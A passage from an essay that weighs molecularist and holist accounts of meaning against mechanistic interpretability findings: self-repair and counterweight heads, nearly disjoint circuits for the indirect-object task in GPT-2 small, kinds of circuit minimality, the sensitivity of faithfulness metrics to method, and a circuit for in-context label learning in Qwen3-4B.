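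But a standing counterweight can produce the same pattern. Suppose a core contributes 4 points and the counterweight from the table contributes −1, for a total of 3.

| What the researcher removes | Total | Fall from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – |
| The core | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The counterweight | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Both | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Removing both components has an effect of 3, twice the sum of their individual effects (1.5), even though the counterweight was active from the start.

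Gong and colleagues' ranking is more informative because it picks out components whose effect grows in size once the main heads are removed. The counterweight in the table would rank low, since its effect shrinks from 1 point against the answer to half a point in favour. The documented backup heads ranked high, so most of their effects must have grown. But measurements in the intact model also identified these heads somewhat better than chance, which suggests they are not completely dormant.

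Even a component that is completely dormant in the intact model can be a standing counterweight. For example, a component with own = 1.5 and $\gamma$ = −1.5 contributes nothing in the intact model because the two terms cancel, so ablating it changes nothing. At dose 0 it contributes 1.5 points. It meets both Gong and colleagues' standard for a dormant backup and Ahmad and colleagues' standard for a counterweight with a standing coupling. The two descriptions conflict only if the component does not respond at all to small changes in the core. Ahmad and colleagues call that genuine gating and say their results do not rule it out.

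A head that is inactive on one task can also be active on others. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, which suggests that these are ordinary heads rather than spares. They first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but came to suspect that many cases are by-products of putting a model into a state that no input would produce.

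Even if compensation is a standing coupling, it still requires a second source of information. A counterweight that stops opposing "Mary" can reduce the damage, but it can't supply the information that "Mary" is the answer. If the model still favours the right name after losing its name movers, some other component must be supplying that name, and the backup heads do this by copying it themselves. Similarly, all the models that Ahmad and colleagues checked for this still favoured the right verdict on average with the core fully reversed, so they must have had other information about which statements were true.

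### One mechanism with a wider boundary

The indirect-object circuit seemed to have two possible boundaries, one around the heads that are active in the intact model and another around those that would be active if others failed. To the extent that compensation is a standing coupling, the two boundaries are the same, and the molecularist doesn't have to decide whether an idle second circuit belongs to the inference cluster. The boundary is also easier to look for, because an experimenter could make small changes to one component and see which others respond, instead of destroying components in pairs to find the right combination.

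But the boundary now has to include components that work against the conclusion, and there may be a great many of them. Ahmad and colleagues cite Mark Oskin's study of 18 models, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. Couplings also vary in strength, with no obvious gap between a weak coupling and no coupling. In Qwen, the slopes that passed the test ranged in size from 1.16 to 0.002. Six of the 13 components that failed did so narrowly, and some of them might well have passed if more statements had been tested. A holist could take this as a physical version of the claim that there is no principled place to stop.

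The molecularist can reply that a component may affect an inference without being part of what makes it that inference. Suppose a text that already contains the word "dead" continues "Brutus killed Caesar, so Caesar is". Head 10.7 would tend to lower the score of "dead", and it would do the same to "asleep" or "Tuesday" if the model were about to repeat either word. Its response depends on which word the model is predicting, not on why the model predicts it. Removing the head would change how confidently the model concludes that Caesar is dead, but the connection between killing and dying would remain. The molecularist can leave the erasing MLPs in Chinchilla 7B out of the cluster for the same reason, since they also respond to the leading candidate.

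This reply is harder to apply to the counterweights in the true/false task, because many of them promote or suppress words closely related to the verdict, such as "wrong", "lie" and "illusion". The holist might see them as a small network of meanings that affect one another. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose these components for their connection with such words, and did not run the same test on components for unrelated words like "koala". The result would favour the molecularist if the couplings stopped at the vocabulary of truth and falsity, or the holist if they spread evenly through the model. The weights hint that the couplings are uneven, since the strongest counterweight in Gemma matched the core's output 34 standard deviations more closely than randomly chosen neurons in its layer did.

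## Two nearly disjoint circuits for one task

Xi Chen and colleagues argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a language model can have many mechanisms for the same task, with almost no connections in common. This goes further than finding that a single mechanism includes counterweights and is therefore larger than the circuit a researcher first finds. They reject the common assumption, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, that each of a model's abilities depends on a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism. If they are right, a molecularist who identifies an inference cluster with a circuit has to explain why it is that circuit and not one of the others.

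### Subgraphs that work alone

Most circuit experiments replace activations outside the circuit with average activations or activations from another prompt. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that these replacements can still carry information about the task, so parts outside the circuit may still help it. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead, the performance of circuits found by earlier methods, including the well-known one for indirect objects, fell to near chance. Wang and colleagues had avoided zero ablation because its results were noisy, but Yu and colleagues think the noise came from incomplete circuits.

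Researchers now call a subgraph that passes this stricter test a sheaf. It must contribute causally to the full model's behaviour and also perform the task alone when every other edge contributes zero.

Chen and colleagues look for sheaves made of edges. They split each attention head into its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. This gives GPT-2 small about 32,500 edges.

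### A search that penalises overlap

The search builds on DiscoGP, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. Roughly speaking, edges with a value above one half stay on and the others go off, with some random noise during training so that the search tries different combinations. The model's own weights never change. Chen and colleagues adjust the numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

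$$\text{Loss} = \text{Fidelity} + w_1\,\text{Sparsity} + w_2\,\text{Completeness} + w_3\,\text{Overlap}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much the last three terms count.

- **Fidelity** is low when the edges that are on, running alone, give a high probability to the full model's answer.
- **Sparsity** is the average of $\sigma(l_e)$ over all edges, so it rewards small sheaves.
- **Completeness** concerns the remainder, which is the model without the sheaf. It is lowest when the remainder gives every possible answer the same probability. If there are two answers and the remainder gives the right one probability $p$, the term is $-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)$ for each prompt. This is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1.20 when $p$ is 0.9.
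- **Overlap** adds up $\sigma(l_e)$ over the edges in $R$, the sheaf found earlier, and divides by the total number of edges. It makes reusing those edges costly.

The first three terms come from DiscoGP. The overlap term is new, and it pushes each search away from the sheaves that earlier searches found.

### Two sheaves, then twenty

For the indirect-object task, the search produced two sheaves with these properties:

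| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the sheaf | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the repeated name, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The sheaves share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is roughly double the about 46 edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share, but it is still very small.

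The two sheaves share almost no connections, but they share most of their components. Each uses about 70 per cent of the components in the graph, and 64.2 per cent of the components that appear in either sheaf appear in both. Each sheaf is also less compact than its share of the edges suggests, which matters to a molecularist who hopes to find a small set of components behind an inference.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The 20 sheaves had an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent and covered 7,382 edges between them, but only 11 edges belonged to all 20. When the researchers dropped the overlap penalty and changed only the random starting point, 20 of the 6,560 edges belonged to every sheaf. The penalty therefore increases the variety but isn't its only source.

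The sheaves share a small core of edges and draw on a limited part of the model. Twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the sheaves did. The researchers conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, but a shrinking overlap is weak evidence for this, because the set of edges common to all sheaves can never grow as more are added.

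Results on other tasks were similar. Pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 8 per cent on six grammatical tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing", and by 11 per cent on completing variable names in Python documentation. The second sheaf was usually somewhat less accurate than the first, and the largest gap was 91.3 per cent against 98.0. The evidence from another model, Pythia-160M, is weaker because its 20 indirect-object sheaves averaged just under 80 per cent accuracy.

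Other search methods also gave varying results. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, found different circuits depending on the order in which it processed the heads within a layer, although that order has no significance. With Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two indirect-object circuits was 6.4 per cent when the circuits only had to favour the right answer, and 34 per cent when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary.

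Chen and colleagues think the stricter requirement only makes the method look stable, because it favours edges unrelated to the task. But we would also expect the method to look stable if many subgraphs can pick the right one of two names and far fewer can do it the way the model does.

### An output that is A or B

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show how one behaviour can have several perfect circuits. A network takes an input X of 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The circuit {A} keeps node A and holds B at 0, so setting B to another value has no effect on the circuit. The circuit {B} does the reverse.

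| Input and intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual faithfulness test covers only the first two rows, where all three circuits match the network. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we reject {A, B}, the only circuit that includes both pathways, and are left with a tie between {A} and {B}. Nothing about the network can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves it unchanged.

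The last two rows rule out {A} and {B}. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit {B} still gives 0, so it omits something that affects the output. Setting B to 1 reveals the same fault in {A}. Only {A, B} is right in every row. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermination, and recommends asking more questions of the network instead of strengthening the preference for simplicity. If at least one candidate is correct on every question, further questions can only reduce the number of perfect candidates.

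But these interventions don't show whether B works alongside A or is only a backup. If B copied X only when A was 0, every output in the table would be the same. We would have to check B's value while the intact network processes X = 1, which would be 1 if B is a parallel pathway and 0 if it is a backup. Chen and colleagues say that their sheaves in GPT-2, unlike the backup heads and the Hydra effect, are "already present and active during standard model operation". Showing that each sheaf works alone does not establish that it is active in the intact model.

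### What "minimal" can mean

Researchers often treat the smallest faithful circuit as the best explanation, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. It illustrates them with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. Node $v_1$ carries $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$. Nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ are 1 when exactly one input is 1, and $v_6$ is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. Since $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel out, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, the output always equals $x_2$.

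| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a node whose removal makes it fail | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node makes it fail | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes makes it fail | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $v_1$ |

The last two circuits have no node in common, yet neither contains anything superfluous. There are five subset-minimal circuits, $v_1$ alone and four pairs. A search that removes one node at a time finds none of them. It can remove $v_6$, but then it has to stop with five nodes, even though $v_1$ alone would be enough, because removing any one of the five makes the circuit fail.

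This network has only one smallest circuit, but that doesn't make it the right explanation. The circuit consists only of $v_1$, so it can't reflect the fact that flipping $v_2$ changes the network's output. The smallest circuit produces the right outputs with the fewest of the network's parts, and the network itself may produce them differently.

### Networks small enough to check completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of trained networks are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

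The researchers tried both usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret its neurons as logic gates. Many circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm, look for neurons that carry its intermediate values, and then change those neurons to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. More than one algorithm passed this check perfectly, and the same algorithm could match different groups of neurons.

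Evans and Davies answered Quine's challenge by appealing to a speaker's internal states. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to their networks' internal states and still could not single out one set of rules using the field's usual criteria. One could define exclusive "or" as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These definitions are equivalent but use different intermediate steps, so a molecularist might be unable to tell from the network which rules give the word its meaning.

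Chen and colleagues point out that these networks and tasks are very simple, and that "circuit" means something different in a transformer. The result shows that perfect scores on the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but explanations of language models may not be equally ambiguous.

### Three edges through a head that suppresses names

The 11 edges common to all 20 indirect-object sheaves form a working circuit that, on its own, chooses the right name over 90 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for a smaller circuit and found one with three edges that scores 86.7 per cent. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, from the first MLP to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

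This head is a surprising one to find there, because copy suppression normally makes it work against the right answer. The researchers don't explain how the chain succeeds, but its wiring suggests a reason. The second edge supplies only the values, which determine what the head copies. The queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so the head should attend equally to every word. If it still lowers the score of whatever it attends to, it will penalise each word in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

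If this explanation is correct, the search has found a way that GPT-2's parts can solve the task when rearranged, but that the intact model doesn't use. The sheaf cuts the connections that determine where a head attends, which turns a head that normally hinders the right answer into one that produces it. This is easy to check by looking at where head 10.7 attends when the three edges run alone.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of these three edges is essential on its own. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. But removing any two, or all three, reduces it to about 31 per cent, so the edges may still be essential as a group. It is unclear why a second cut does so much harm when one cut already breaks the chain. Accuracy of 31 per cent is well below chance. The damaged model ranks the repeated name higher on more than two thirds of the prompts,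 so it still has information about which name was repeated.

They also ran the search with all three edges forbidden and found no sheaf with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They did find accurate sheaves when they split the task according to the order of the names. In half of the prompts the right answer is the first name, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and in the other half it is the second. Splitting the task this way makes it much easier, because a sheaf that always chose the first name would score perfectly on one half without detecting that a name was repeated. Accurate sheaves for the separate halves therefore don't show that the model can do the whole task without the three edges. A sheaf that always chose the first name also wouldn't be a causal common factor for the whole pattern, since it would fail on half of the transitions.

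### More circuits than possible outcomes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, so that the effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same sum, just as at least two of any 13 people must have birthdays in the same month. Two such circuits certainly exist if

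$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

The left side is the number of ways to choose $s$ edges from $E$. On the right, $B$ is the most that an edge can contribute to any score, $\delta$ is the difference small enough to ignore, and $D$ is the number of scores compared across all the prompts. If the left side exceeds the right by a wide enough margin, some matching pair must also share few edges.

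This condition can hold only if there are more edges than scores, because the left side is always less than $2^E$ and the right side is at least $2^D$. The proof counts edges more coarsely than the experiments do. Under its count, a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small has only 156 edges, so the guarantee can't apply to a test with 156 or more prompts. Matching circuits may still exist, since the right side is only an upper limit on the number of different sums.

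Two circuits with matching sums could also both be wrong. To conclude that both give the model's answers, the proof assumes that pruning changes the model's scores only slightly. It also assumes that contributions simply add up near the intact model's normal state, although a sheaf removes about 96 per cent of the edges. The argument makes it plausible that large models have many sufficient subgraphs, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

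### Why the second sheaf does not take over

If we remove A from the small A-or-B network, B still produces the right output every time. But when Chen and colleagues removed sheaf A from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, even though the remainder contained 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges and sheaf B on its own was always right.

The search objective partly explains this result, because its completeness term favours sheaves whose removal leaves the model guessing. Accuracy near 50 per cent therefore shows that the training worked, but we can't infer from it what happens when we remove a typical set of edges that can do the task. The objective can't be the whole explanation, though, because the remainder still contains most of another sheaf that should be able to do the task.

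Sheaf B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with sheaf A. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the three-edge chain is among these edges, but it belongs to every sheaf in the series of 20, and removing it lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. If sheaf B also relies on a small core that it shares with sheaf A, removing sheaf A would remove that core too. The two sheaves would then be different extensions of the same core rather than independent mechanisms.

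Another possibility is that the rest of the model lowers the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. Sheaf B's edges make up less than 4 per cent of those left after sheaf A is removed, and the other edges are no longer set to zero. In the following invented example, each sheaf raises the relative score by 2 points, and everything else lowers it by 2.

| Parts that are running | Score | Result |
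|---|---|---|
| A, B and the rest | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | Right name |
| A alone | 2 | Right name |
| B alone | 2 | Right name |
| B and the rest | 2 − 2 = 0 | No preference |
| A and the rest | 2 − 2 = 0 | No preference |

This reproduces the pattern in the experiment even though A and B share nothing. Similarly, either of two people could push a car alone on level ground, but on a slope they have to push together. Setting everything outside a sheaf to zero is like moving the car to level ground.

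If GPT-2 works like this, the intact model needs both A and B. They are parts of one larger mechanism rather than alternatives, and counting the sheaves doesn't tell us how many mechanisms there are. The earlier finding that models contain many components that lower the score of the predicted word makes this reasonably plausible.

Running sheaf B by itself without the 96 shared edges would help distinguish between these explanations. If it still produced the right name, the shared edges could not explain the failure, and interference from the rest of the model would be the likely cause. If it failed, sheaf B would depend on at least some of the edges it shares with sheaf A.

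### Does the intact model use these circuits?

Chen and colleagues say that the mechanisms such methods find are "clearly meaningful and causally relevant", rather than products of the search, and that each is one of many valid ways to carry out the task. Accuracy falls when a sheaf is removed, which gives some support to the claim of causal relevance. The support would be stronger if removing random sets of 1,158 edges did much less damage. Even then, causal relevance wouldn't show that a sheaf is a mechanism for the task. Each of the two people pushing the car uphill is causally relevant to its movement, but neither can move it alone.

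The search may have too much freedom. There are $2^{32{,}500}$ ways to switch about 32,500 edges on or off, and the search only has to find one that picks the right name out of two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for making so many comparisons. To guard against this kind of problem, the paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. In one test, classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the same layer in randomised copies of the model.

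Chen and colleagues do not report two controls that could be run for sheaves. The first is to run the search on randomised copies of GPT-2 and measure how accurately the resulting subgraphs choose the right name. The second is to search the real GPT-2 for a subgraph that always prefers the wrong name. If the search found one with about 1,000 edges and 100 per cent accuracy, we could infer very little about the intact model from a subgraph's success in isolation.

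As a more direct test, suggested by the A-or-B example, a researcher could run the whole model and change only the signals on the edges unique to sheaf B, giving them the values they have when the two names swap roles. If the model's preference moves towards the other name, those edges carry information that the model uses. The researcher could then do the same for sheaf A. If each sheaf affected the intact model's answer, and its signals there matched those it has when running alone, that would be good evidence that GPT-2 uses both to do the task.

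Another way to compare the sheaves with the model is to check whether they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name much more often when an extra sentence repeats the right one. A sheaf that does the task the way the model does should fail on many of the same prompts. One that only counts how often each name occurs would probably respond differently, because both names occur twice in these prompts.

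## How much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for

A circuit that works the way its model does should also fail on the same prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran GPT-2 small and the original 26-head indirect-object circuit on the kind of prompt that Wang and colleagues had used to mislead the model, adding one or two sentences, such as "Mary was happy", that repeat the right name. Discarding every repeated name leaves no answer on these prompts, so the circuit should do badly too.

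| Times the right name occurs | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse as the correct name became more frequent, but the circuit still chose that name almost every time. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high accuracy to the way it was tested. The original circuit has a route from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary", because the original prompts mention Mary only once. Mean ablation blocks every route outside the circuit, so these heads detect the repetition of "John" but not of "Mary". The routes the researchers included therefore determine in advance which name the circuit avoids.

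Searches for circuits on the new prompts found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. These circuits achieved 77 and 78 per cent of the model's score. The original set of heads therefore also suited the new prompts, but the original list of connections was missing some that the original prompts could not reveal.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit's performance matches the full model's, so a score above 1 is also a mismatch. A circuit that outperforms its model either omits something that lowers the model's performance or benefits from something the model doesn't have. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses one score that rewards a circuit for doing the task well and another that penalises any distance from the full model, in either direction.

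### How the method changes the score

Even on the original prompts, the indirect-object circuit's score of 87 per cent depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit in 2024. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave a median score well above 100 per cent, although this method most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit. Ablating at every position in the text lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices made them negative, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

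The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide, the circuit achieves 99.8 per cent of the model's score, even though it matches the model on neither prompt. If we divide first, the two prompts score 75 and 10,000 per cent, and the average is about 5,000 per cent. Real prompts vary in much the same way, with a few scoring tens of thousands of per cent.

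The choice of ablation also affects what counts as part of the task. One test case is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, so they knew its mechanism in advance. At each position in a string, it computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every string. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are correct, because zero ablation counts keeping track of position as part of the task and resample ablation does not.

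Similarly, mean ablation preserves whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name after "gave a drink to", so the 87 per cent doesn't measure how much of that prediction the circuit accounts for.

### A circuit for learning labels from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a simple form of it in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B. A typical prompt has up to a dozen lines, each with a sentence, an arrow and an invented label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label.

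Gao and Gao describe a circuit that works like a lookup table:

| Heads | Number in Qwen3-4B | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 16 | Register that a label has occurred before |
| Pooling heads | Not stated | Carry that information to the end of the prompt |
| Writers | About 20 | At each label, record the class of the sentence before it |
| Query heads | 2 | Work out the class of the new sentence |
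| Readers | About 90 | Find the labels with a matching class and copy them |
| Copiers | Not stated | Turn what the readers collected into scores |
| Brakes | 24 | Lower the score of the most recent label |

If no label has occurred twice, the readers attend mainly to the first word of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

The researchers measure success by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87. When they used a different sentence of the same class, it changed by only 0.08. The model evidently records the sentence's class at the label rather than its exact content, as Davies's test requires of a mechanism that treats many inputs alike.

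### What the named heads do alone

To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced every other head's output with its output on a comparable prompt. They did this only at the final arrow, where the model gives its answer. All heads ran normally on the rest of the prompt, including the labels, where the writers act, so the test shows whether the named heads can read the table but not whether they can build it.

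The count started at 67 heads, too few to include all of the 90 or so readers. Further searches raised it to 79, and a later study with real words as labels raised it to 189. The margins below follow from the changes Gao and Gao report. "Symbol" labels are pairs like "foo" and "bar", and "rare" labels are pairs like "zorp" and "quil".

| Heads left running at the final arrow | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare labels |
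|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| The 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| The 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set of 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin. In this version of the test, the heads keep 49 per cent with symbol labels and 59 per cent with rare labels. An appendix gives 65 per cent with rare labels for a set of 91 heads, but does not define that set.

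The 189 heads do more than twice as well as the whole model. On balance, the later-layer heads outside the circuit also lower the margin. With symbol labels, removing those in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in these layers because nothing outside it is needed to reach the model's margin. But that margin is 0.55, and removing either group of heads changed it by well over half that amount. These heads are therefore part of how the model arrives at its margin, just as the negative heads are part of the indirect-object circuit.

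Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness counts distance from the model in either direction, so by that definition adding the last 110 heads made the circuit less faithful. With symbol labels, the 79 heads miss the model's margin by 0.28 and the 189 heads miss it by 0.89. The random set of 189 misses it by 0.64, which makes it the more faithful of the two large sets, although it hardly prefers either label. The result for the 189 heads is good evidence that they can do the task, but it isn't evidence that the model does the task the same way.

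These figures also depend on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the margin was about −0.8 whether they kept the named heads, a random set or no heads, so the test could not distinguish between these cases. When they first tried resampling, they took the replacement values from the same prompt with a different pair of invented labels. The examples in that prompt had the same pattern, so the replacement values could contain useful information. With symbol labels, the 79 heads then seemed to outperform the whole model by 0.49, but they fell short by 0.28 after the researchers corrected the mistake.

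### Many weak heads

Gao and Gao acknowledge that their account differs from a sparse circuit, in which each of a few heads is necessary. The largest loss from removing any one head in Qwen3-4B was 0.14, for a query head, and the largest for a reader was 0.09. Removing 20 readers together caused a loss of 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Removing the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39.

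They explain this partly by the limit on how much a head can write. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. If this limit were the only reason for having so many readers, amplifying a few of them should make up for removing the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 with rare labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of this loss, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result. The other readers must therefore supply information that these three lack. Gao and Gao have not run the weaker test of minimality that Wang and colleagues used, in which a head can count as necessary even if it is needed only after other heads have been removed.

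Molecularism limits the number of inferences, not the number of heads, so a large set of weak heads is not a problem in itself. But as with the backup heads, the boundary then depends on how small a contribution we are willing to ignore.

### Attribution concentrated in a few components

Some circuits look far more compact. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for the mechanisms behind semantic roles, the parts that things play in an event. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in a preposition. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a destination such as "office". Changing "to" to "with" calls for an instrument such as "truck". Completing these prompts is closer to word meaning than copying a name is, since understanding "deliver" plausibly involves knowing that deliveries have destinations.

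For each connection in the model, they estimated how much the score of the right word would change if the connection carried its signal from the other prompt. This estimate is the connection's attribution. They kept the 200 connections with the largest attributions, and in Pythia-1B these joined 31 to 36 components. According to the abstract, 28 components hold 89 to 92 per cent of the attribution. In the detailed results for Pythia-1B, 20 components hold 89 to 93 per cent across the eight roles.

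Aljaafari and colleagues calculate this percentage within the 200 connections they have already selected. It excludes whatever the rest of the model contributes, so it doesn't measure the components' share of the model's behaviour. Even if attribution were spread evenly over the 31 to 36 components, 20 of them would account for between 56 and 65 per cent of it. The calculation also doesn't distinguish between connections that help produce the right answer and those that hinder it.

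One has to run a circuit to find out how much it can do. Aljaafari and colleagues did this and scored the results on a scale from 0, for a model with no connections active, to 1, for the full model. On the original prompts, the instrument circuit scored about 0.64 and the location circuit about 0.78, although their top 20 components held 92 and 90 per cent of the attribution. On reworded prompts, such as those with "using the" in place of "with the", they scored 0.66 and 0.73. The similar scores suggest that the circuits don't depend on one particular preposition, but in both cases a substantial part of the full model's performance is missing.

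The pairs also limit what we can learn about "deliver" from the circuits. The prompts in each pair are identical up to the preposition, so signals from the earlier words are the same in both and receive no attribution. The experiment mainly measures how the model's response to "to" differs from its response to "with". In one generated prompt, a driver "sent the wall to the", which suggests that the model can choose a suitable kind of noun without making much sense of the event.

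### Three readings of the remainder

Suppose a circuit for the inference from "Brutus killed Caesar" to "Caesar died" produces 70 per cent of a model's preference for "died" over "survived". The remaining 30 per cent could be noise, general language processing, or further inferences that belong to the meaning of "kill". Only further inferences would be a problem for molecularism, because the cluster of inferences that makes up the meaning of "kill" would then be larger than the circuit. A researcher could try to distinguish these possibilities by removing everything outside the circuit that contributes to the preference, and then testing the model on other material.

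| What the remainder is | New sentences about killing | Other inferences from "kill" | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
| General processing | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Further inferences | Worse | Worse | Little change |

Heads whose individual effects are small enough to look like noise can still matter together. Gao and Gao found that, for 636 of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 of Qwen3-4B, removing the head alone changed the margin by no more than about 0.02. But removing all the heads in these layers outside the 79-head set reduced the margin by 0.16 with symbol labels and 0.29 with rare ones. They attribute this drop to the loss of processing that works out what the new sentence is about, which they treat as an input to the circuit. If they are right, this processing is probably general, and we would expect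 removing it to harm many other tasks.

Comparing types of ablation can also help identify general processing. If a circuit does badly when the researcher sets the activations outside it to zero but well when she replaces them with their averages, the ablated parts supply something that stays constant across the averaged texts, which might be the prediction that a verb comes next. But if all those texts are about killing, the averages will also preserve whatever "kill" contributes every time. That could include the inferences the researcher is looking for, so she would need to average over sentences with many different verbs.

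Gao and Gao's study with real words as labels shows that a remainder can contain information about meaning. When the labels matched the sentences, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food, Qwen3-4B favoured the right label by an average margin of 5.40. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the examples paired animals with "food", the margin fell to 0.35. Following the examples raises the margin in both cases, but following the meanings of the words raises it in the first case and lowers it in the second. Half the sum of the two margins, 2.87, therefore measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures the influence of meaning.

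The 189 heads account for nearly all of the first part when they run alone with resampled values. The second part seems to come largely from elsewhere. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit caused a drop of 3.8 when the labels were fitting words but only 1.1 when they were symbols. The step from a sentence about a dog to the word "animal" is close to an inference that a molecularist might include in the meaning of "dog". Gao and Gao were looking for the mechanism that follows the examples, so their circuit is not flawed for leaving this step out. But tests with invented labels alone could not have revealed this omission.

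Finding such an inference in the remainder would not by itself refute molecularism. If removing the remainder also stops the model from inferring that Brutus caused the death, the circuit for "died" covers only part of the cluster. Most molecularists would expect the cluster to contain both inferences. If removing it stops the model from inferring that Brutus committed a crime, the remainder may include collateral belief, which this experiment separates from meaning no better than Davies's test does.

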